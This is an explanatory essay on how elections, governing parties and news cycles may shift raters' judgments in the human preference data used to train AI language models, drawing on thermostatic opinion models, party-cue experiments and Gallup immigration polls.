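# How the political calendar can bias the human preference data used to align AI

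## How preference data is made, and why its date might matter

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human preference data, which are records of people's judgments about which of two answers is better, or how good a single answer is. The raters who supply these judgments are often paid contractors. They may be working before or after an election, under one government or another, or in a week when migration dominates the news. Political scientists have long found that the public's answers to political questions change with these conditions. If two identical teams of raters judged the same answers a year apart, the resulting models might therefore respond differently when users asked them about politics.

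Nobody seems to have run exactly that comparison. Any answer has to combine evidence on whether opinion shifts, whether raters' choices shift with it, and whether the shift persists in a trained model. The evidence is much better for voters than for raters, and much of what people can say about AI training is still inference.

### From two answers to a trained model

In an invented example, a user's question (the prompt) is "Should the United States admit more immigrants?" A language model produces two answers. Answer A starts with labour shortages and economic growth, then covers the costs. Answer B starts with pressure on the border, housing and schools, then covers the benefits. Both are accurate, polite and about the same length. A rater reads them side by side and picks the one they think is better.

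The method relies on the fact that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on training with human feedback. The rater only has to choose the better of the two answers on the screen, so the winner may still be wrong or even bad. Raters aren't asked for their views on immigration. In a December 2024 notice, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy as examples of its reviewers' criteria. Criteria like these are probably enough to decide most comparisons, but not the one between A and B, where the rater has to fall back on some sense of what an answer about immigration should lead with.

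Raters often mark their choice on a graded scale, either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie. Developers then usually keep only which response won, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. On the eight-point scale, even an indifferent rater has to pick a side. If a rater's passing mood changes any results, it will change these close calls.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer next fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly raters would score an answer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952:

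P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

P is the probability that a rater picks A, r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores for the two answers to this prompt, and exp is the exponential function. P depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 makes P one half, a gap of 1 makes it about 0.73, and a gap of 2 about 0.88. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from votes. If 50 of 100 raters pick A, the best-fitting gap is 0, and if 60 do, it is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Few real pairs get close to 100 votes. The reward model is a neural network that the developer fits to a large number of different pairs, and it generalises, so a tilt among raters toward answers like A would also raise the scores of similar answers that no rater saw. The formula has no term for the date, so a vote from October counts the same as one from the following May.

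The last stage trains the language model itself, which specialists call the policy (unrelated to government policy). The developer has it write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty with weight β limits how far it moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the trained model's odds of giving A rather than B equal its starting odds multiplied by exp((r_A − r_B)/β). Suppose a model starts out giving A and B equally often, and the reward gap is the 0.41 from the 60–40 vote. With β at 1, the trained model gives A 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, a common setting, it gives A about 98% of the time. If the raters had split evenly, it would have stayed at 50%. Real training stops short of the ideal, sometimes well short, but it can still turn a modest tilt among raters into a larger one in the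 model.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. DPO still relies on preferences collected at a particular time. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a paper on training AI with human feedback that changes over time, points out that RLHF and DPO both assume stable preferences. In RLHF, the developer fits the reward model to a fixed dataset, then keeps it unchanged while the language model trains.

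Developers can also have an AI model compare answers in place of a rater, using written rules. Anthropic, for example, gives Claude a "constitution", a set of principles such as "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy". This removes the rater's mood from each comparison, although the time at which people wrote the principles might have influenced them too. According to Lambert, the balance of human and AI judgments behind the latest models is unknown. If the human share is small, raters' moods may have little direct influence.

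### How a judgment forms

RLHF treats a rater's click as a measurement of a preference the rater already has. Many public opinion researchers doubt that survey answers work this way. The political scientist John Zaller gives the best-known alternative in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argues that most people have no finished opinion on most issues and instead hold a set of considerations, which are reasons to lean one way or the other.

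Zaller's receive-accept-sample model describes where this stock of considerations comes from and how people use it. People receive political messages, many of them from politicians and the media, and those who follow politics more closely receive more. They accept messages that fit their predispositions and resist those that clash, provided they know enough to notice the clash. When someone asks them a question, they sample from the considerations that come to mind, which recent ones do more easily, and answer with roughly the average.

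Suppose a rater holds ten considerations about immigration, five favourable and five not. In a quiet month, a fair mix comes to mind, and answers A and B look about equally good. After three weeks of headlines about the border, most of what comes to mind concerns the border, and B seems more to the point. The rater hasn't been persuaded of anything and still holds all ten considerations. A year of one-sided messages, however, can change which considerations the rater holds, and that change should outlast the headlines.

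In the model, people's opinions need not all move together, because attentive people take in more messages than inattentive people but accept a smaller share of them. Zaller later backed away from the strongest version of the theory, conceding in 1998 that political elites have less influence over the public than his book had claimed.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions whether RLHF captures real preferences. It argues that a theory of survey answers often applies to people paid to compare chatbot answers when the judgment involves values. The paper starts from Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart barely correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion, and survey researchers call such people's answers non-attitudes.

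Ghafouri and colleagues then looked for unstable judgments in two sets of ratings, PluriHarms and PRISM (people's scored conversations with AI models). Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. These are large changes, but careless clicking or confusing wording could produce such inconsistency as easily as the news could. They also acknowledge that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than answering an abstract survey question, and that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. So if the calendar matters, it should affect the choice between A and B, but hardly affect a choice between two answers about how to fix a bicycle.

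### Three ways a date can enter the data

The date when preference data is collected can affect what raters see. When people write their own prompts, they take some topics from the news, so a week of headlines about the border will probably lead to more questions about immigration. Lambert explains that developers want judgments on answers from the current family of models, because those judgments work best for training it. The same prompt would therefore also usually come with different answers a year later.

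The date can also affect who does the judging, because data vendors hire and lose workers over time and may recruit in new places. Suppose 70% of one party's supporters pick response A and 30% of everyone else does. If that party's share of the raters rises from 40% to 55%, support for A rises from 46% to 52%, even though no one has changed their mind.

The date can also affect how the same people judge the same pair of answers. The opening question isolates this effect by keeping the answers and the make-up of the two teams fixed. Political science offers several reasons to expect it. News coverage changes which considerations come to mind. Party cues, which are signals of where a party or its leader stands, give supporters a position to adopt. The public also tends to want less of a policy once government supplies more of it, which researchers call the thermostatic response. Apart from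 politics, buyers and vendors agree on detailed instructions for raters, and a new version can change the judgments even when the raters' politics stay the same.

Two real datasets from different years will usually differ in all these respects at once, so a gap between them is weak evidence of a change in political mood. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls part of this problem "annotator drift", meaning that labels change over time. It lists drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. That advice is sensible for a rater who has become sloppy, but less obviously right for one whose views have changed along with the public's. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert treats drift as a deeper problem because preferences shift during and after labelling, which violates one of the conditions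 for representing what a person wants with a single fixed score.

Even when raters' judgments have really changed, the change may be temporary or lasting. Say the share who prefer A rises from 50% in spring to 60% in autumn. If it is back at 50% the next spring, a developer who trained on the autumn data has preserved a preference that raters no longer hold. If it stays at 60% for years, the spring data is the misleading set. Groups can also disagree in a stable way. If one party's supporters favour A at 70% and the other's at 30% every year, the date doesn't affect either figure, but a change in the mix of raters can shift the overall share and look like a change in opinion. A developer with data from a single collection window (the span of dates over which raters supplied a dataset's judgments) sees only the 60% and cannot tell which of these cases produced it.

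### What developers disclose about collection

Preference data can be collected in a period short enough to fall entirely inside an election campaign. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract, worth about $500,000, which might run for six weeks with a delivery every week; larger contracts vary a lot. The early weeks go to calibration, and buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Buyers can't always move the dates, because vendors allocate their workers weeks or months ahead. But big developers buy repeatedly. Collection for Meta's Llama 2 ran through 14 stages, and spreading purchases over a longer period should reduce the influence of the mood in any one month.

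For most commercial models, outsiders cannot tell which of these patterns applies. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Developers of closed models disclose less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on public disclosure. The companies averaged 31% on how they acquire data, with Anthropic at 25% and OpenAI at 8%. IBM scored 100%, which shows that companies can disclose this information. The index's twelve items on data acquisition cover things like sources, instructions and pay, but not when raters did their work, so even a company with a perfect score may not have disclosed the timing.

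Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, from the same project, shows roughly how much detail is usually disclosed. Anthropic gets human-generated data from internal teams and various outside vendors, and treats other details as proprietary. It has published instructions for raters in the past, but the scorers could not tell whether it still uses them.

A California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires developers to post a summary of their training data that covers twelve topics. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, lists the period during which the developer collected the data as one of those topics. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law. Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) that a federal appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November,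 and that the duty to disclose remains in effect.

AI developers have so far disclosed little about when they collect preference data. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* gives one collection period, about 2018 to the present, for everything from web text to the work of human trainers. Anthropic's training data disclosure lists human preference data as one of its data types. Johnston's critical reading of that document, *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes it as saying that collection from labelling services happens "on an ongoing basis throughout model development cycles". A reader couldn't tell from either company's statement whether people judged a model's answers on immigration in the month before an election or the year after one.

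## How public opinion moves against government policy

The polling company Gallup found that the share of American adults who said immigration should decrease fell from 55% in June 2024 to 30% a year later (*Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated*, 2025). In a well-tested model from political science, opinion can swing like this even if everyone still wants the same amount of immigration as before.

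### Wanting more or less than there is now

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to the thermostat in a house. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and turns it off once the room is warm enough. In the same way, people who think government does too little ask for more, and they stop asking once they get it. The model comes down to one line:

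R = P* − P

P* is the level of policy that people want, and P is the level they have. R, their relative preference, is how much more or less they want than they have now. For the public as a whole, P* is the level that the median person wants. Wlezien assumes only that some people want more than others, not that they have a specific level in mind.

Here is an invented example, with spending on some programme in billions:

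| Year | Level people want (P*) | Level they have (P) | Relative preference (R) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 50 | +10 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | +2 |
| 3 | 60 | 65 | −5 |
| 4 | 75 | 65 | +10 |

Between years 1 and 3, the public goes from wanting more to wanting less, although its preferred level stays at 60. In year 4, R is back at +10, although the preferred level has risen by 15. Someone who sees only the last column would wrongly conclude that the preferred level fell by year 3 and returned to its original value in year 4.

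Pollsters usually see only the last column, because few people could name the right sum for national defence. Surveys instead ask whether the country is spending too much, too little or about the right amount. Soroka (2017), in *The Importance and Variability of Public Responsiveness to Policy*, gives American welfare spending as a real example of the year 4 problem. Over about 40 years, the balance between "too little" and "too much" showed no lasting rise, although Soroka's estimate of the amount people wanted did rise, largely because of economic conditions.

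### How strongly opinion responds

Wlezien tested the model on American surveys and budgets from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as net support, the percentage of people who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". When Congress voted to increase defence spending by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 points. Wlezien controlled for changes in how Americans felt about the Soviet Union, which he used as a stand-in for P*. He had only fifteen yearly observations, but the estimate changed little, to about 2.5 points, when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years with the biggest increases.

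Public opinion also responded quickly. People reacted to the budget decision rather than the later spending, and most of the reaction seen in March surveys had already appeared in a poll the previous December. If raters behave like survey respondents, their opinions could shift between two deliveries of the same dataset.

The effect was much weaker for social programmes. A 1% rise in total social appropriations lowered net support by only 0.18 points, and people mostly didn't react to the budgets of individual programmes, though welfare was a partial exception. Wlezien found no reliable response on crime, foreign aid or space exploration.

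Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of democracy*, extended the work to Britain and Canada, using two equations. The first describes how the public responds to policy:

R_t = a + β₁P_t + β₂W_t + e_t

Here t is the year, and W stands for measurable things that might change what people want, such as unemployment and inflation. The constant a sets the baseline, and e covers everything the model leaves out. If the public behaves like a thermostat, β₁ is negative, so more policy goes with less demand for it.

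The second equation describes how policy responds to the public:

ΔP_t = ρ + β₃R_(t−1) + β₄Z_(t−1) + μ_t

ΔP is the change in policy since the year before, and R_(t−1) is the previous year's relative preference. Z covers other influences, such as which party governs, while ρ and μ correspond to a and e. A positive β₃ means policy tends to move in the direction the public wanted.

Together, the equations form a loop. Suppose people want 10 units more than they have, and government closes half the gap each year. The gap falls to 5, then to 2.5, and soon people want little further change. Real opinion doesn't settle this neatly. Wlezien notes that American preferences grew more conservative through the 1970s and more liberal through the 1980s, and concludes that policy only partly follows opinion.

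The evidence for the first equation is good, though the strength of the response varies a lot. In the United States, Soroka and Wlezien found that an extra $10 billion for defence, about 3.3%, lowered net support by 2.1 points. This response is much weaker than the 1995 estimate, partly because they counted money spent instead of money voted. In Britain, a rise of about 4% in defence spending lowered net support by 15 points. Canadians responded reliably in only a few areas, and mostly to the general direction of domestic spending.

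Soroka and Wlezien had expected this order because in a federal country several governments share responsibility for the same services, which makes it harder to tell what "the government" is doing. Soroka's later comparison of 13 countries fits that explanation, with a clear response in centralised countries and one close to zero in highly federal ones. Opinion can still respond under federalism. Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found a response to state spending on education and welfare, depending on how prominent the issue was in people's minds.

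The main source for the second equation is a later book by Soroka and Wlezien. Coggins, Stimson and colleagues summarise it in *Beyond the Thermostat* as showing that citizens in all three countries ask for changes in policy and get them. Soroka and Wlezien say that a positive β₃ doesn't prove that politicians are obeying the public, because both may be reacting to something else. The first equation matters more for preference data, since it is the one that predicts what a rater would say in a given year.

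### Which issues follow the party in power

Although most people have little idea what is in the budget, Soroka and Wlezien argue in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) that television and newspapers give them a good signal of where policy is heading. They say the public as a whole responds to this signal, not just the best informed. Soroka's slides describe a collection of about 600,000 newspaper articles on defence from 1980 to 2015. Nearly 40% mentioned spending, and the direction they reported was roughly right.

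Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, think Americans can guess which way policy is moving from just two things they generally know: who the president is, and that Democrats tend to expand government and Republicans to shrink it. They call this the implied thermostat, and their example is Barack Obama's health care law. Its central requirement, that people buy insurance, came from a conservative think tank, and the plan resembled one that a Republican governor had introduced in Massachusetts. The public still saw it as a liberal law because a Democratic president championed it and almost only Democrats voted for it.

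*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by the same four researchers, shows how large the effect could be in principle. In a hypothetical example, Democratic governments sit at 30 and Republican ones at 70 on a scale from 0 on the left to 100 on the right. A third of the public is to the left of 30, a third is between the parties and a third is to the right of 70, and nobody's views change. Under a Democratic government, only the left-hand third says that government should do more. Under a Republican one, the middle third says so too, which raises the share from 33.3% to 66.7%. Real swings should be smaller and slower, since many people answer "about right" and governments need time to change policy.

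If people take their cue from the party in power, opinion should act like a thermostat only on issues where the parties regularly disagree. Atkinson and colleagues divide issues into three kinds. On partisan issues, such as taxes, health care and the size of government, opinion should move away from the president's party. On nonpartisan issues, such as space exploration and national parks, both parties do much the same in office, so a change of president gives the public nothing to react to. On cultural-shift issues, such as equal rights for Black Americans, women and gay people, P* itself moves in one direction for decades, as individuals change their minds and more liberal generations replace older ones. A new president doesn't reverse that trend.

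Coggins and colleagues tested this on decades of American polls. Opinion moved away from the president's party on 20 of 21 partisan issues, and in about half of those cases the movement was too large to attribute to chance. Opinion moved that way on only four of ten nonpartisan issues, and never reliably. On the three equality issues, opinion became more liberal by roughly four to seven points a decade, whoever was president. The result on partisan issues is hard to dismiss, although the researchers sorted the issues by their own judgment, which makes the test less strict than it looks.

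These movements were small, though. The median partisan issue moved by a little under half a point a year, or about two points over a four-year term. Defence moved much faster, at 2.4 points a year. On most political subjects, then, these movements alone would probably make a dataset from one presidency only slightly different from a dataset from the next.

Researchers still disagree about whether people react to policy or to the party label. Wlezien (1995) found no sign that the president's party explained the response. In *What moves (spending) mood?* (2025), Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin studied American attitudes to spending on education, the environment, health and welfare from 1976 to 2019, and found that both now matter. An extra $100 billion of total social spending lowered net support by about 2.4 points, or 2.1 after accounting for the president's party. A Democratic president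 lowered it by a further 3 points. They suggest that cues from the president's party have become more important over time.

Preferences on different subjects rise and fall together, partly because economic growth raises the amount people want the government to spend on most things. People also respond to total social spending more than to the budget for any one programme. Along with the president's party, these influences account for roughly half of the variation in preferences over time. Attitudes to education fit the pattern poorly.

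Earlier research that Van Hauwaert and colleagues review found that preferences also tend to move in parallel across social groups. When high earners become more conservative, low earners usually do too, even though the two groups start from different positions. Other studies found the same pattern across levels of education, between men and women, and between liberals and conservatives. This may be because these groups share a government and an economy. Recruiting raters from many backgrounds would therefore do little to cancel out these shifts.

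### Immigration under two presidents

Immigration is a harder case for the model because opinion on it has moved so much. Gallup asks Americans whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased", which is a relative question like the ones about spending. The share answering "decreased" rose from 31% in 2021, the first year of Joe Biden's presidency, to 38% in 2022, 41% in 2023 and 55% in 2024. It fell to 30% in 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office that January, and was 29% in 2026. The one-point change between 2025 and 2026 is within the four-point margin of error given in Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), the full results of that year's poll. The 25-point fall between 2024 and 2025 is far too large to be sampling error.

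The party breakdown for the last three polls is as follows:

| Share wanting immigration decreased | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All adults | 55% | 30% | 29% |
| Republicans | 88% | 48% | 48% |
| Independents | 51% | 30% | 25% |
| Democrats | 28% | 16% | 19% |

Demand for less immigration grew under a Democratic president and shrank under a Republican who restricted it, as the thermostat model predicts. Answers to Gallup's other questions suggest that many people's underlying wishes changed less than the headline figure. Support for a relative proposal, hiring "significantly more" border patrol agents, fell from 76% in 2024 to 49% in 2026. Support for a fixed proposal, deporting all immigrants who are in the country illegally, fell only from 47% to 39%.

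In 2025, Gallup attributed the change to a sharp fall in illegal border crossings. This explanation can fit the thermostat, because the question is about the level of immigration rather than the law, so fewer crossings are themselves a fall in P. But crossings can also fall for reasons unrelated to policy, and opinion would then be following events instead of the government. Opinion followed events in 2001, when the share wanting less immigration jumped from 41% in June to 58% in October, after the attacks of 11 September, with the same president in office.

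Alternatively, Republicans may have shifted because they were pleased to have their own president. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* (2026) lists the change of administration and shifting political messages among the likely reasons for the Republican swing. In 2025, 85% of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of immigration. But loyalty can't explain why Democrats moved in the same direction, since only 2% of them approved, and it also fits independents poorly. The size of the Republican swing doesn't show that loyalty caused it, because 88% of Republicans wanted a decrease in immigration in 2024, so they had the most people whom a decrease could satisfy.

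Republicans' support for a border wall, more agents and deportation stayed high in 2025, even as the share of them wanting less immigration fell 40 points. People who still wanted strict policy and thought they were now getting it would answer this way, but so would loyal Trump supporters, because these were Trump's policies. Gallup's polls can't show how far supporters adopt a leader's positions.

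Older polls count against the simplest version of the theory, in which only the president's party matters. Under Bill Clinton, the share wanting less immigration fell from 65% in 1993 to 38% in 2000. Under Obama, it fell from 50% in 2009 to 38% in 2016. If the theory were right, the share should have risen under both Democrats. Perhaps the parties were not yet far enough apart on immigration to give the public a clear cue, or other things mattered more.

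The thermostatic effect probably explains part of the swing in opinion on immigration after 2024, but the polls don't show how much. People also changed their views on whether immigration is good, not just on whether they want more or less of it than there is now. The share of Americans calling immigration a good thing for the country rose from 64% to 79% in 2025, then slipped to 73%. Among Republicans it rose 25 points and then fell 14, and Trump was in office for both the 2025 poll and the later one.

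### Relative and absolute judgments in rating tasks

Nobody seems to have looked for a thermostatic response among raters, so any effect on AI training is inferred. The reason to expect one is that some of the answers raters judge are relative in the same way as Gallup's question.

Suppose a chatbot's answer recommends that a country tighten its asylum rules. On an invented scale of strictness from 0 to 100, a rater wants the rules at 50. If they currently stand at 30, the rater agrees with the answer. If a new government then moves them to 70, the same rater disagrees with the same answer. A reward model trained only on the first judgment would learn that this rater favors stricter rules, even though the rater wants them at 50. If the answer had instead recommended a fixed policy, such as a right of appeal for every applicant, a rater whose views hadn't changed should judge it the same way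 before and after the change.

Rating forms can raise the same problem. If a form asks whether an answer is "too strict" or "too permissive", the rater has to decide what to compare it with. The date shouldn't matter if raters use their own idea of the right policy, which is a fixed standard, but it can matter if they use the current law or what most people seem to think, because those change. A developer couldn't tell from the rating which comparison the rater made.

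A stated rule can keep ratings from shifting with the government if raters can apply it by looking only at the answer. "Give the main argument on each side about equal space" is such a rule, so it should produce much the same ratings under any government. "Avoid extreme positions" sounds just as firm, but which positions count as extreme depends on what views other people hold.

However, wording only partly explains thermostatic opinion. Coggins and colleagues found that relative questions don't produce it by themselves. Polls on aid to cities, public lands and space exploration use relative wording, yet opinion on them did not move thermostatically. Many of the questions about equality were also relative, and the answers still trended one way. Asking whether immigration is a good thing involves no comparison with current policy, yet the answers moved by 15 points in a year. So a developer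 who removed every "too strict" from the rating form would probably make the ratings somewhat steadier, but on an issue as contested as immigration they could still shift after a change of government.

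## How party leaders' positions divide opinion

When opinion moves against government policy, supporters of different parties usually move in the same direction, but a party leader's position can divide them. According to a post on an LSE blog (2020), Republicans had supported free trade for years, then quickly turned against it during the 2016 campaign while Donald Trump was attacking trade agreements.

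Such a split can begin when a party leader takes a position on an issue, often one that most people have thought little about. Some of the leader's supporters adopt the position. Supporters of other parties may ignore it, or turn against it because of who is promoting it. If enough people change their views, a person's party becomes a good predictor of their opinion on the issue. Political scientists call this partisan sorting.

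A leader's position can divide opinion by party without changing the national average. Suppose two parties have equal numbers of supporters, and half of each group favours higher tariffs. One party's leader then endorses higher tariffs. Support rises to 65% among that party's supporters and falls to 35% among the other's, so a national poll still shows 50%. But the party mix of a team of raters, which made no difference before, now affects the result. If 60% of the team come from the leader's party, support within the team rises from 50% to 53%.

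### Experiments with party labels

In a much-cited experiment reported in *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Cohen had American students read what looked like a newspaper report about a welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and added food stamps, full medical insurance and help with housing. The other paid $250 a month, with few extras and a lifetime limit of 18 months. The first was at least as generous as any real programme at the time, and the second at least as strict. Some students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans backed the plan. The others read that 95% of House Republicans and 10% of House Democrats backed it.

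Party backing affected students' support far more than the content of the plans did. On a scale of support from 1 to 7, liberal students gave a plan 5.46 on average if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservative students gave a plan 5.49 on average if Republicans backed it and 2.69 if Democrats did. Neither group showed a direct preference for the plan that suited its ideology.

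Cohen then checked what students thought of the plans when the report named no party. Other students learned that Republicans backed the generous plan and Democrats the strict one, the opposite of what most people would expect.

| Average support (1–7) | Generous plan | Strict plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals, no party named | 4.75 | 3.31 |
| Liberals, parties named | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Conservatives, no party named | 3.00 | 4.71 |
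| Conservatives, parties named | 5.00 | 3.57 |

Each liberal read only one plan, but the conservatives read both side by side, much as a rater compares two answers, and the labels still reversed their preference. Students who saw the labels said they had read as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered about as many details.

These very large effects come from very small samples, and the side-by-side result comes from just 28 conservatives. Cohen also recruited committed partisans and told them that their party was nearly unanimous, which would make almost any cue look strong. Cohen expected less influence on issues such as abortion, where people already know what is morally at stake for them.

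Trump's first election gave researchers a way to separate loyalty to a party from loyalty to an ideology, because Trump had made both conservative and liberal policy statements. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, showed people real statements of both kinds. A Republican who cared mainly about conservative principles should have accepted the conservative ones and rejected the liberal ones. Many accepted the position in either direction. The most likely to do so were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, awkwardly, people who called themselves conservatives. Democrats responded to Barack Obama's positions too, though less strongly, according to the later paper *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*

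Cohen found that students who knew more about welfare followed their party just as much as students who knew less. The disagreement with Barber and Pope may come from the samples, since psychology students probably differ less in political knowledge than the public does.

### When parties really change position

If most Republicans agree with Trump on trade, they may have adopted his view, or opponents of free trade may have become Republicans. Outside an experiment, it is hard to tell which happened, but researchers can separate the two with a panel, a survey that questions the same people repeatedly over time.

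In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz compared people's views before and after campaigns, wars and other upheavals. Even when an issue became prominent, voters rarely switched to the politician who agreed with them on it. They more often picked a politician first and then adopted that politician's views.

Lenz (2009) had similarly concluded, in *Learning and Opinion Change, Not Priming*, that learning and opinion change explained four supposed cases of priming, the effect in which heavy news coverage of an issue makes people give it more weight when they judge politicians. The evidence for priming was that views on the issue and support for a candidate came to match more closely, but this would also happen if people changed their views to fit their candidate. Lenz used panels to re-examine the four cases. For preference data, a month of headlines may therefore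 both bring immigration to a rater's mind and teach the rater what their party's leader thinks about it.

*How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) describes the best natural experiment, which took place in Denmark. After the 2008 financial crisis, Slothuus and Bisgaard guessed that parties would soon have to propose welfare cuts, so they began asking a panel about possible cuts before any party had proposed them. In 2010, the governing Liberal Party and its ally, the Danish People's Party, decided to cut the maximum period of unemployment benefit from four years to two. Then, in a New Year's speech in 2011, the prime minister called for abolishing a popular early retirement scheme.

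Average support for the benefit cut among the two parties' voters rose from 0.57 to 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, and support for ending early retirement rose from 0.69 to 0.87, according to *When parties change their position, voters follow*, an account by the researchers' own faculty, Aarhus BSS. Compared with similar people whose party hadn't changed position, the shift was around 15 points out of 100 on both issues. The surveys before and after one of the announcements were less than two months apart, which leaves little time for other events to explain the change. Average support was already above the middle of the scale, so the parties' new positions partly matched what their voters already thought. But Slothuus and Bisgaard report that supporters who had opposed welfare cuts also changed their minds.

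Finnish voters' preferences also shifted in response to welfare reforms by their own parties, according to Nemčok, Wass and Vesa's *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*. In 2013, before New Zealand's government announced a referendum on changing the national flag, a panel survey asked people about the change. When it asked them again in 2016, about 30.5% of National Party voters and 27.5% of Labour voters had moved closer to their leader's position, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters’ Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*. The New Zealand evidence is weaker than the Danish evidence because three years passed between the surveys, and some people would have changed their answer anyway.

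Opponents don't always move away from a party leader's position. In Denmark, the other parties' voters kept their views, so the gap opened only because the party's own voters moved. *Endorsements vs. information*, a series of experiments on health messages in the United States during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that endorsements by partisan figures often made people less willing to get vaccinated, and that endorsements by Trump polarised them. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information rarely had either effect.

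### Why some cues work better than others

In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* (2021), Tappin and Hewitt showed Americans Trump's and Obama's actual positions on five issues, such as foreign aid and a single-payer health system. Opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, or about 8% of the whole scale, compared with roughly 15% in Denmark and 40% or more in Cohen's first experiment. The designs differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who took Cohen's result as typical would badly overestimate the problem.

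Some of the variation comes from the choice of issue. Tappin (2023), in *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects*, combined older data with a new experiment on 34 American policy issues. Differences between issues were plausibly one-third to two-thirds as large as the differences between published studies. Researchers therefore can't use an experiment on welfare to predict how far a cue would move ratings of answers about trade. Effects may vary partly because opinion starts in different places, as Guisinger and Saunders (2016) argue for foreign policy. If nearly all of a leader's supporters already agree, the leader has few people left to persuade.

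Tappin and Mckay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, ran two large experiments to test whether people follow parties because they know too little about a policy or because they don't think hard enough. Giving people information about the policy weakened the cue's influence, but getting them to think harder did not. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that most people barely changed their policy views after seeing party cues in real news coverage. One reason may be that ordinary news tends to describe the policy as well as the politics.

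In *Party over Pocketbook*, Slothuus and Bisgaard report a separate experiment in which party cues worked at least as well as usual on policies that affected people directly, but didn't turn people against their own interests.

*Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) found that arguments persuaded partisans no less when they knew their party leader disagreed. This matters for preference data because raters who ignored arguments out of party loyalty would mark down any answer that disagreed with their leader, however good its evidence. The study tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues with more than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Joe Biden. Before giving an opinion, participants saw their leader's position, an argument against it, both or neither. In one case, Trump voters read that waterboarding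 rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump supported waterboarding.

The arguments persuaded people about as much whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. The leader's position often had the larger effect, but the two effects were separate. In a hypothetical example, a Trump voter starts at 4 on a seven-point scale of support for a policy. An argument against the policy lowers support by 0.3, and learning that Trump favours it raises support by 0.5. The voter ends up at 4.2, but would have ended up at 4.5 if loyalty to Trump had blocked the argument.

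In preference data, an answer with better evidence should therefore keep most of its advantage even among raters whose leader disagrees with it. But the experiment presented the leaders' positions without supporting arguments, which partisan media often supply in real life, according to MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023). A rater who has heard the leader's case may be harder to persuade.

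### How long cue-driven opinions last

In most experiments, people read the cue and give their opinion within minutes. Tappin and Hewitt mainly wanted to find out whether the effect lasts, so they surveyed the same people again three days later without showing the cues. Of the 879 people who started, 773 completed both surveys. About half of the effect remained. It lasted at least as well among participants who hadn't been asked for any opinions in the first survey, so people weren't just remembering and repeating an earlier answer.

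The only comparable experiment that Tappin and Hewitt knew of, by Alexander Coppock, found a smaller initial effect and no sign of it ten days later. The two results may well agree, because if half of an effect disappears every three days, only about a tenth is left after ten, which would be very hard to detect. But Tappin and Hewitt's estimate of the decay is rough. Their interval for the share remaining after three days runs from 10% to 84%, and at 84%, more than half would remain on day ten. The effects of arguments seem to last longer. In another experiment they cite, about half the effect of reading a newspaper opinion piece remained after a month.

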